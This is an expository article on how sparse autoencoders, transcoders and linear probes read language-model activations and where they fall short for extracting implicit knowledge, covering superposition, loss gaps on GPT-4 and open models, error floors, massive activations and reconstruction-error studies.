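# Limits of sparse autoencoders, transcoders and concept probes for extracting knowledge from language models

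## What sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes read

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It computes long lists of numbers to turn input text into output text, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and linear probes are among the field's main tools. They appeal to researchers partly because they might recover what a model has learned but does not write down. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list extracting latent knowledge among the field's goals. They reason that if a network outperforms every human-designed tool in some science, it presumably represents something about the world that nobody yet knows.

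### From text to activations

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, then transforms what has arrived there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

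h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added since. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer, either in the residual stream or inside a component such as the MLP.

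The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. This procedure doesn't assign concepts to particular places in the vector, so researchers have to search for where each concept is represented.

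### Superposition

Reading a single neuron, one entry in the vector inside an MLP, often fails in language models because many neurons respond to several things with no evident connection. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes superposition as an explanation. In this account, the model computes with variables called features and represents each one as a direction in activation space. An activation is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In superposition, the model has more features than the space has dimensions.

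A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. A measurement along one direction then picks up traces of the others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. This interference is manageable because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and because features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other.

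"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions when those features are rarely active. It trained tiny networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

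Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what generalises from toy networks to real ones. Sharkey and colleagues ask whether superposition is a true account of large models or just a convenient one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings of meaningful features with a more complicated shape than a single direction, which is evidence against the simplest version of that account. Sparse dictionaries nevertheless assume that each activation is made up of a few features out of a great many, each with its own direction. If that is right, one can try to learn the full list of directions and then work out which few are present in a given activation.

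### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model without changing that model's weights. Its learned units are called latents. Many papers call them features, but Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latents" because "feature" already has several meanings, and it is uncertain whether a given latent matches anything the model uses.

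The standard form appears in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. For an activation x, an encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here z holds one number per latent, E and D are matrices, and a and b are constant offsets, all of them learned. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is the direction belonging to one latent, and the columns together with their latents form the dictionary. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training minimises

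‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by λ. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without this second term, the autoencoder could rebuild its input and separate nothing, because there are far more latents than dimensions. But if λ is too large, information is lost. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

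The main variants differ in how they decide which latents stay on:

- ReLU autoencoders keep every positive value and rely on the penalty, which also shrinks the values that survive.
- TopK autoencoders keep the k largest values and zero the rest, so they need no penalty.
- JumpReLU autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, learn a threshold for each latent, zero whatever falls below it and penalise L0 directly.

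Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, at least as faithfully as a TopK autoencoder at equal sparsity. But they describe sparsity and faithfulness as in tension, and for a given training method and dictionary size, improving one typically worsens the other.

### Transcoders and probes

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, feed it the input of an MLP and train it to predict that MLP's output:

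‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. An SAE therefore describes the state of the model at one point, while a transcoder imitates a step of its computation. The dictionaries are large: *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each. A cross-layer transcoder predicts contributions to the MLP outputs of later layers as well.

A linear probe is much simpler. Someone picks a concept, collects texts with and without it, records the activations and fits a classifier:

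p = σ(w · x + b)

Training sets the vector w and the number b, and w · x is the sum of the entrywise products. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so p serves as the probability that the concept is present. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probe" in work on image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. They kept the probes from influencing the network.

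Probes usually need labelled examples (though some are unsupervised), so the user must already know what to look for. SAEs and transcoders need no labels. This is their main appeal for finding knowledge that nobody thought to ask about, but the user must interpret the latents afterwards.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers and which stores three features there. French text has the direction (1, 0), text about food has (0, 1), and questions have (−0.6, −0.8). The text at hand is a question in French that has nothing to do with food. French is present at strength 2 and question at strength 1, so the activation is

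x = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (1.4, −0.8)

In this example, the best possible dictionary for an SAE has exactly the model's own three directions. The encoder measures x along those same directions, with all offsets at zero. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues read their features back in this way, as the equations in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) show.

| Latent | True strength | Encoder's measurement | After ReLU |
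|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Food | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Question | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |

Only the French latent fires. The rebuilt vector is (1.4, 0) and the reconstruction error is (0, −0.8). The dictionary contains the exact direction for the question, but the overlap with French lowers the question's measurement by 1.2, so the question is missing from the rebuilt vector.

A better encoder for this text measures French along (1, −0.75) and questions along (0, −1.25). It returns exactly 2 and 1, with zero error. But on a French text about food with activation (2, 1), the same encoder gives French a strength of 1.25 when the true strength is 2. No encoder of this kind gets every pair right, because its measuring direction for French would have to be perpendicular to both the food and question directions, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

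The sparsity penalty can also give a wrong reading a lower training loss than the correct one. With λ at 0.5, the reading that leaves out the question has a loss of 0.64 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.34 on this token, while the correct reading has a loss of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

A probe for questions with w = (0, −5) and b = −2 computes 4 − 2 = 2 on the same activation, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so it classifies the text as a question with fair confidence. It uses only the second number in the vector, which the SAE left in its error. The probe can also miss a question. A question about food, with both features at strength 1, has the activation (−0.6, 0.2), for which the probe's output is about 0.05. Someone who trained the probe on texts that never mention food would have no warning of this failure.

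Two dimensions exaggerate the crowding, since real activations have hundreds or thousands, but adding dimensions does not remove the difficulty. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once.

### What counts as implicit knowledge

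Implicit knowledge is information that a model holds or uses without stating it. Often it is a fact the model has no reason to mention. For example, a chatbot helping with algebra may represent that the user writes like a teenager. It can also be an unstated inference. A model asked for the official language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands can answer "French" without writing "France". Safety researchers worry most about cases where the model writes one thing while its activations carry information that contradicts it. People often call a model's information about what is true its "beliefs", a shorthand that doesn't imply a mental life.

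Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes all read activations, so they can detect only what the model computes on the text it is given. A model that can name the capital of Mongolia may compute nothing about Mongolia while it corrects a French recipe. Finding nothing about Mongolia in those activations therefore doesn't show whether the model knows the capital. Users have to choose texts that lead the model to use the knowledge they are looking for.

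More generally, Sharkey and colleagues argue that sparse dictionaries decompose the inputs and outputs of a model's mechanisms but don't describe the mechanisms themselves. Transcoders partly overcome this limit. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by a number that depends only on the transcoders' weights, so they could examine some connections without running the model on any text. For one latent in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they used the weights alone to find word endings such as "owsky", "zyk" and "chenko", which suggested that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames. But the weights are learned by imitating the MLP on training text, and whether a latent is active still depends on the input text.

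### Present, isolated, correctly labelled, used

Saying that a concept was "found" in a model may mean that the activation contains the information, that the tool isolates it in its own unit, that the unit's label is correct, or that the model uses the information to produce its output. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and note that establishing one of these claims does not establish another.

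The presence of information is the easiest thing to show. Alain and Bengio observe that later layers cannot add information about the input, only make it easier to read. A photograph of a lion and a printout of its file in raw code both contain the lion, but a person can recognise it only in the photograph. So "present" has to mean something like "readable by a simple classifier", and even that standard is easy to meet. On images of handwritten digits, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent when they read the layers of an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites similar results for language, where probes recovered information from randomised representations with surprisingly high accuracy.

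*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the remedies. One is to train the same probe on a randomised copy of the model and compare the results. Another, from Hewitt and Liang, is to randomise the labels, so that the probe can succeed only by memorising, and subtract that score from the real one. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure and more flexible ones badly, which is a good argument for keeping probes linear. I think these precautions are enough for a property like "is in French", which anyone can see in the text.

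A reader can't tell from the text alone whether a statement about chemistry is true. A probe that correctly classifies such statements, on facts absent from its own training examples, is therefore better evidence that the model has learned something than a probe that detects a property of the text.

A model can represent a concept without any single latent isolating it. In the toy example, the probe found the question, but no latent fired for it. In real dictionaries, a concept can split across several latents. A specialised latent can also fire in place of a broader one. For example, a latent for French text can stay off on French recipes because a narrower "French recipe" latent fires instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive latent does not prove that the information is absent. A successful search may also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out that although researchers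 have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, other structures that matter for refusal may remain undiscovered.

Labels usually come from reading the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, and they tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit from earlier work that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every occurrence of "stop" still scored highly, because the scoring method gave far more weight to catching true cases than to avoiding false ones. A probe's label comes from its training data and can be wrong in the same way. If all the French examples are recipes, a probe labelled "French" may detect recipes instead.

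It is hardest to establish that a model uses the information a probe or SAE finds. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value for some property, which made the property useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's representations. To test for use, researchers change the activation along the supposed feature and watch the output. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports such tests on small artificial languages. The SAEs produced meaningful latents, but editing them did not have the intended effects. The paper predicts the same for large models, but its experiments do not test this.

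Even a successful edit can be misleading about what the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the model's answer by activating a dormant pathway. Conversely, if a model has redundant pathways, removing a feature it does use may not change the output.

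## GPT-4 with a dictionary inserted: the loss gap

To test a whole dictionary, researchers replace a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its next-token loss rises. This rise is called the loss gap. In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that, with the reconstructions inserted, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

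### How the experiment worked

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream activations for 40 billion tokens. They took the activations from a single point five sixths of the way through the layers, because they wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token. Each text was 64 tokens long. Before training, they centred each activation and scaled it to length one so that all activations counted equally.

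Large dictionaries tend to accumulate dead latents, which have stopped firing. In runs without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of latents died. Gao and colleagues started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and decoder, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to model the remaining error. Only 7 per cent of the 16 million latents were dead at the end of training.

Some of the surviving latents fired on the same concept in several languages, or on technical ideas such as algebraic rings. The team also took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment, the language of a text or a person's occupation, and found the single latent that best predicted the answers to each. These predictions improved during training, although the training did not use the tasks, and they were better than predictions from the best single entries of the raw activation vector.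 But when the team sampled a latent's activations at random, a large fraction did not fit one clear concept, especially in GPT-4.

To measure the loss gap, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 up to the chosen layer, replaced each activation with its reconstruction, and let the last sixth of the network finish the prediction from the reconstructions alone. The resulting loss matched that of a language model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* lists this among the method's limitations. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues also reported that the dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, "loss recovered".

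### Two scores for one gap

Loss recovered compares the damage done by the dictionary with the damage done by deleting the activation. Researchers first set the activation to zero, so that the remaining layers receive nothing about the text, and record the loss. They then compute

loss recovered = [L(zero) − L(dictionary)] / [L(zero) − L(original)]

A perfect dictionary scores 1, and a dictionary no better than deletion scores 0.

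The compute-equivalent measure asks how much training compute a model of the same design would need to reach L(dictionary). This requires a curve that relates loss to compute. Such curves usually have the form

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

where C is the compute and E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, which more compute brings down.

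The two published scores can describe the same gap. The numbers below are assumed for illustration, not measured on GPT-4. Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Original loss | 2.0 |
| Loss with the activation set to zero | 12.0 |
| Loss with the dictionary inserted | 2.18 |
| Reducible part of the original loss | 1.5 |
| Exponent a | 0.05 |

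The loss gap is 0.18 nats. On the older measure,

loss recovered = (12.0 − 2.18) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 0.982

On the newer one, the gap raises the reducible loss from 1.5 to 1.68, and the equivalent share of compute is

(1.68 / 1.5)^(−1/0.05) = 1.12^(−20) ≈ 0.10

A dictionary can recover 98.2 per cent of the loss and still leave the model equivalent to one trained with a tenth of the compute. Loss recovered, the older score, is so high because its baseline sets the residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that nearly any reconstruction does better. With the same assumed numbers, a loss gap of one nat would still score 90 per cent, but the compute curve would equate the damaged model with one trained on about one 27,000th of the compute. Gao and colleagues object to loss recovered for this reason and prefer the compute-equivalent measure.

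Their measure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the exponent in the example were 0.1, the same 0.18 nats would correspond to 32 per cent of the compute, and if it were 0.03, to about 2 per cent. Fitting the exponent requires a set of models trained in the same way with different compute budgets, which outside researchers rarely have. The gap in nats can be calculated without the curve, but it is only comparable between dictionaries for the same model, layer and text.

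### Why the dictionary does not hold "10 per cent of the knowledge"

The 10 per cent in this result is a share of training compute, not of what GPT-4 knows. Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so most of what a model learns takes little compute. A model that guesses evenly among 100,000 possible tokens has a loss of 11.5 nats. On the curve assumed above, a tenth of the compute lowers this to 2.18, and the full compute lowers it to 2.0.

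The comparison also matches only the average loss, so GPT-4 with a dictionary inserted and a smaller model may fail on different tokens. For example, the damaged GPT-4 may still get right a chemistry fact that the smaller model never learned, but fail to close a bracket, which a much weaker model would do easily.

A large loss gap doesn't prove that information is missing from the activation, either. The insertion discards the reconstruction error, but the original activation still contains it, and a probe can use information in it, as the probe for questions did in the two-dimensional example. Also, a latent can reliably indicate one concept even if the dictionary as a whole reconstructs activations badly. Someone checking whether a text is about rings in algebra needs only the latent for that topic.

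A dictionary could have a loss gap of zero and still be useless. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with infinitely many latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent active at a time. Each latent would stand for one exact activation, so the dictionary would reveal no structure.

They therefore tried a stricter test on GPT-2 small, which measures how much of the model's performance remains when only the explainable part is kept. For each latent, an automatic method searched for short token patterns, which could include wildcards, that predict when the latent fires. They then computed the latents' values from these patterns instead of from the activations, decoded the result and inserted it into the model. This preserved more of GPT-2's performance than an explanation based on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and larger, sparser dictionaries did better. The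 patterns are crude, so the remaining gap is partly due to the explanation method.

The 10 per cent figure is still a serious problem for anyone hoping to account for everything a frontier model does. Developers pay for ten times the compute because the resulting model is better, and inserting the dictionary raises the loss by about as much as that extra compute lowers it. A researcher reading only the latents would miss what makes the model interesting if the lost part consists of its most advanced abilities. The loss matters much less if the lost part is mostly slightly blurred probabilities, but an average loss cannot distinguish these cases.

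### What an average hides about rare facts

Suppose one token in every million depends on a particular fact. The original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and with the dictionary inserted this falls to 0.001. The loss on that token rises by ln(0.9/0.001) = 6.8 nats, but the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0000068 nats. At these assumed rates, the dictionary would have to lose about 26,000 such facts to produce a gap of 0.18 nats.

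The same 0.18 nats could also come from a small loss of confidence on every token. Each correct token's probability would fall by about 16 per cent, from 0.9 to 0.75, for example. The right answer would still be the most likely, and the model might not lose any facts.

Training also minimises an average error, so it too gives little weight to rare concepts, whose latents improve the reconstruction on very few tokens. Gao and colleagues typically count a latent as dead once it has failed to fire for 10 million tokens, and an extra loss term then trains it to model the remaining error. A latent for a concept that appears less often than that would be retrained in this way even if it worked perfectly. They describe one firing per 10 million tokens as "in some sense" the minimum frequency, although rarer latents may survive because the extra term has a small weight.

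The 10 per cent figure also comes from texts of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues say may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. They found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct than earlier ones, and they attribute this to activations containing more features as a text goes on. This matters for implicit knowledge, because a model may need a long conversation before it can infer a user's age or profession, and the dictionary could well do worse on conversations of that length.

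Researchers need to test a dictionary on texts that involve a body of rare facts to find out whether it covers them. They can also report how the loss gap is distributed across tokens, including those where it is largest, rather than only the mean.

### The scaling law and its floor

One natural response is to train a larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained many autoencoders on GPT-4 with different numbers of latents, n, and different numbers of active latents, k, and fitted a formula to the reconstruction error:

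error(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k × ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

They normalise the error so that 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation and 0 is a perfect reconstruction. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second term does not contain n at all, so it sets a floor that extra latents cannot lower. At k = 128, ln k is 4.85, and the floor is

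exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 4.85) = exp(−1.73) ≈ 0.18

With k fixed at 128, the whole formula reduces to about 2.14 × n^(−0.221) + 0.177, which gives these values:

| Latents | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.101 | 0.177 | 0.278 |
| 16 million | 0.055 | 0.177 | 0.232 |
| 1 billion | 0.022 | 0.177 | 0.199 |
| 1 trillion | 0.005 | 0.177 | 0.182 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond any dictionary in the experiment. OpenAI suggests that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts may take billions or trillions of features. If the formula holds that far, even a trillion latents would leave 18 per cent of the normalised error at this sparsity. The formula describes autoencoders trained until they stop improving. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent autoencoder that long, so the second row is not its measured error.

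Allowing more latents to fire lowers the floor very slowly, from 0.20 at k = 32 to 0.18 at k = 128. Halving the 0.18 floor would take about 3,500 times as many active latents, but the formula stops applying long before that, because reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, dictionaries with k = 512 learned many latents that fired on a large share of tokens, and removing a latent had less interpretable effects.

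Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor, because an arbitrarily large autoencoder can rebuild anything. They included the second term because it made the fit substantially better. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, possibly including some pure noise. To test how noise behaves, they trained autoencoders on random vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell as n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, against roughly n^(−0.26) for real GPT-2 activations. At these rates, halving the error takes about 33 million times as many latents for the random vectors and about 14 times as many for GPT-2. The apparent floor may therefore be a decline too slow to detect over any range one can test. It also applies to error in the activations, so it does not directly show how much loss, or how many concepts, would remain beyond reach.

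Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design, keeping k at 32. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and each increase in dictionary size helped them less. A dictionary size that works for one generation of models will therefore probably be too small for the next.

Training compute also rises quickly with the number of latents, n. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65. If compute per token grows in proportion to n, moving from 16 million latents to a billion would take about 15 times as many tokens and 900 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expect the token trend to break eventually, because each latent would otherwise receive almost no training signal. Compute would then rise even faster.

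### Loss gaps in nine open models

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot repeat the GPT-4 experiment, but they can measure loss gaps in models with public weights. Delisle and Tan did so for nine models from five families in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained TopK autoencoders at each model's middle layer, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each autoencoder had four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, with 64 latents active per token.

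The table gives their results on about 18,000 predictions per model. The last column converts each gap into the average fall in the probability of the correct token, using the geometric mean.

| Model | Latents | Original loss | Loss gap | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 7.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 4.540 | 0.176 | 16.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 3.953 | 0.159 | 14.7% |
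| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 3.190 | 0.108 | 10.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 2.967 | 0.238 | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 2.725 | 0.089 | 8.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | 2.510 | 0.115 | 10.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 3.107 | 0.089 | 8.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 2.884 | 0.080 | 7.7% |

These dictionaries are much smaller than OpenAI's and were trained on one eight-thousandth as many tokens, so the figures are not the best achievable on these models. The figures also can't be ranked against the GPT-4 result, which comes from a different layer, kind of text and measure.

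The comparison between Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B is more informative because both models have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, and Delisle and Tan used the same layer, dictionary size and sparsity for both. The loss gap is nearly three times as large in Pythia as in Llama. The gap therefore depends a great deal on the model, and a good result on one model is weak evidence of a good result on another, even when the dictionaries have the same specification.

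### One direction can hide most of the error

Delisle and Tan mainly study a distortion in how researchers evaluate dictionaries. Many transformers produce massive activations, enormous values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first token of the text. They seem to let attention heads put their weight where it has little effect when no other token is relevant. Because massive activations are so large, most of the variance in the activations can lie along a single direction.

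This inflates a common score called variance explained, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error as a share of total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 99.888 per cent of the variance lies along one direction, and the dictionaries rebuild that direction almost perfectly. They leave 33 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained. But the remainder makes up only 0.112 per cent of the total, so the error on the usual score is

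0.33 × 0.00112 ≈ 0.0004

and variance explained comes out at 99.96 per cent. The arithmetic resembles that of loss recovered, since in each case a huge quantity that is easy to recover makes the rest of the error look negligible.

Even with the dominant direction excluded, the size of the error predicts the loss gap poorly across models. Pythia-70M has the lowest remaining error of the nine models, at 11 per cent, but the second-largest loss gap. Gemma-2-9B has a remaining error of 22 per cent and the smallest gap. The relation can be much more regular within a single model. Gao and colleagues found that the loss gap follows a power law in the reconstruction error when only the dictionary's size changes.

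Delisle and Tan then tried to fix the distortion by removing the dominant direction from the activations, training new dictionaries on what was left, and adding the exact value of the direction back before passing the result to the model. In Qwen-2.5-7B the loss gap fell by 43.8 per cent, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In the other eight models it fell by 0.6 to 10.6 per cent.

The improvement in Qwen comes from retraining the dictionary. Adding the dominant direction to the old reconstructions would probably help little, because the old dictionaries already reconstructed it well. Retraining freed latents to represent other information. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the old dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen pointed partly along the dominant direction. On ordinary tokens, about 27 still did in Qwen, compared with 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B.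 This is a likely reason why Qwen gained so much more.

### The most important latents may be accidents of training

The dominant direction also affects which latents look important. A common way to rank latents is to remove them one at a time from the reconstruction and measure how much the loss rises. The top-ranked latents can be less reproducible than latents picked at random. Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. About 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents in one dictionary had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly picked latents.

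Suppose, for example, that the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). A dictionary can rebuild the activation with one latent at strength 10. It can also use two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 10, because their contributions, (5, 8.7) and (5, −8.7), add up to (10, 0). TopK training does not favor the single latent, since both solutions have zero error and stay within the limit on active latents. Infinitely many other pairs also work, so each training run ends up with its own set.

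Removing one latent of the pair leaves (5, −8.7), which has a large component that the original activation lacked. The loss jumps, and the latent looks important. Delisle and Tan tested this in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models by removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside the dominant direction. This reproduced between 88 and 100 per cent of the rise in loss. The damage came mostly from breaking a cancellation inside the dictionary, so it was little evidence of which concepts the model depends on.

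A penalty on the latents' values discourages such pairs because their total strength is higher (20 in the example, compared with 10 for the single latent). When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the GPT-2 dictionaries, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred across runs rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or error. For existing dictionaries, they recommend excluding from the ranking any latent that points even slightly along the dominant direction. The top 50 remaining latents recurred 77.5 to 96 per cent of the time.

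The corrected ranking also led to better edits. One test used a few top latents to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. In Pythia-1.4B, edits using the ordinary ranking never succeeded, while those using the corrected ranking succeeded in 32 per cent of cases. The improvement was smaller in GPT-2 (9 per cent) and Qwen-2.5-7B (4 per cent). In Gemma-2-2B, whose dominant direction is weaker, edits succeeded about 65 per cent of the time with either ranking.

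None of these corrections makes the dictionaries as a whole reproducible. When Delisle and Tan trained without the dominant direction, between 44 and 68 per cent of all latents recurred across runs, about the same as before. A latent that appears in only one run may still track something real in the activations, but a researcher who cites it as evidence of a concept should check whether it recurs in another run.

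### The large dictionaries of 2025 and 2026

Public dictionaries have grown since the GPT-4 experiment but remain smaller than OpenAI's. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest residual-stream dictionaries have 1 million latents, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Google DeepMind (2025) proposes using the collection to study how a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state, which is one form of implicit knowledge.

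Delisle and Tan checked several of these public collections for the effect of the dominant direction. In Gemma Scope 2, the median error outside that direction was 2.1 times the error given by the usual score. At that ratio, a dictionary with a reported error of 10 per cent would leave about 21 per cent unexplained outside it. The first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 were barely affected, with ratios between 1.02 and 1.05.

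OpenAI's dictionaries avoid the problem because the team centred and scaled each activation. For one GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 10.9 on the raw activations and 1.03 after this step. Gao and colleagues prepared GPT-4's activations in the same way, so massive activations probably don't distort the error floor of 0.18 much.

Loss gaps also vary within a model. For *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and inserted them one at a time. Dictionaries for the residual stream preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next few, and gradually improved in later layers. Dictionaries for attention outputs generally did worse than those for the residual stream or the MLP. The GPT-4 figure comes from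 one late layer, so it may not hold for the rest of that network.

He and colleagues also compared dictionaries with 80 and 160 active latents. The extra latents generally reduced the loss gap but hardly changed the variance explained, so a researcher who measured only variance explained would have missed the improvement.

Some of a loss gap comes from the encoder giving active latents the wrong strength, rather than from concepts missing from the dictionary. Gao and colleagues took GPT-2 dictionaries, kept their directions and the choice of active latents fixed, and recalculated only the strengths. Both the reconstruction error and the next-token loss improved, more for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK ones. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed rule that turns measurements into latent strengths with a trainable curve, then briefly retrained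 the whole autoencoder. This added only 20 parameters and reduced the loss gap at equal sparsity in three open models. For dictionaries that had started with ReLU, most of the gain came from the curve itself.

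## What is in the reconstruction error

A loss gap shows that the reconstruction error affects the model's predictions, but not what the error contains. The error could be noise, which someone reading the latents can ignore. It could also contain concepts the dictionary never learned, or mistakes in how the SAE chooses and scales its latents. Experiments since 2024 suggest a mixture of missing concepts and SAE mistakes, although nobody has separated the two cleanly.

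### SAE errors against random errors

If the error were noise, replacing an activation with its reconstruction should do about as much damage as moving it the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 small with 2 million tokens of text. For each activation, Gurnee picked a random point exactly as far away as the SAE's reconstruction and compared how much each substitute changed the model's predictions. The measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

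KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × ln[P(t) / Q(t)]

P(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, Q(t) is the probability after the substitution, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the predictions stay the same, the divergence is zero.

For dictionaries trained on the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point, depending on the layer. For dictionaries trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. SAEs tend to return vectors that are slightly too short, but shortening the original activation by the same amount had almost no effect, so this does not explain the gap. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it did not come from errors accumulating across the text.

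Individual reconstructions vary widely around these averages. When Gurnee compared each one with 500 random points, many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, while others did far more. Rare tokens were no worse affected than common ones.

A commenter on the post suggested that the result might count in favour of SAEs. The commenter argued that a random vector has little effect because it is nearly perpendicular to every direction that later layers use, whereas a small error in the strength of a real feature changes what those layers use. Gurnee replied that the true explanation was probably more complicated, because this one predicts that reconstructions will always be among the worst points.

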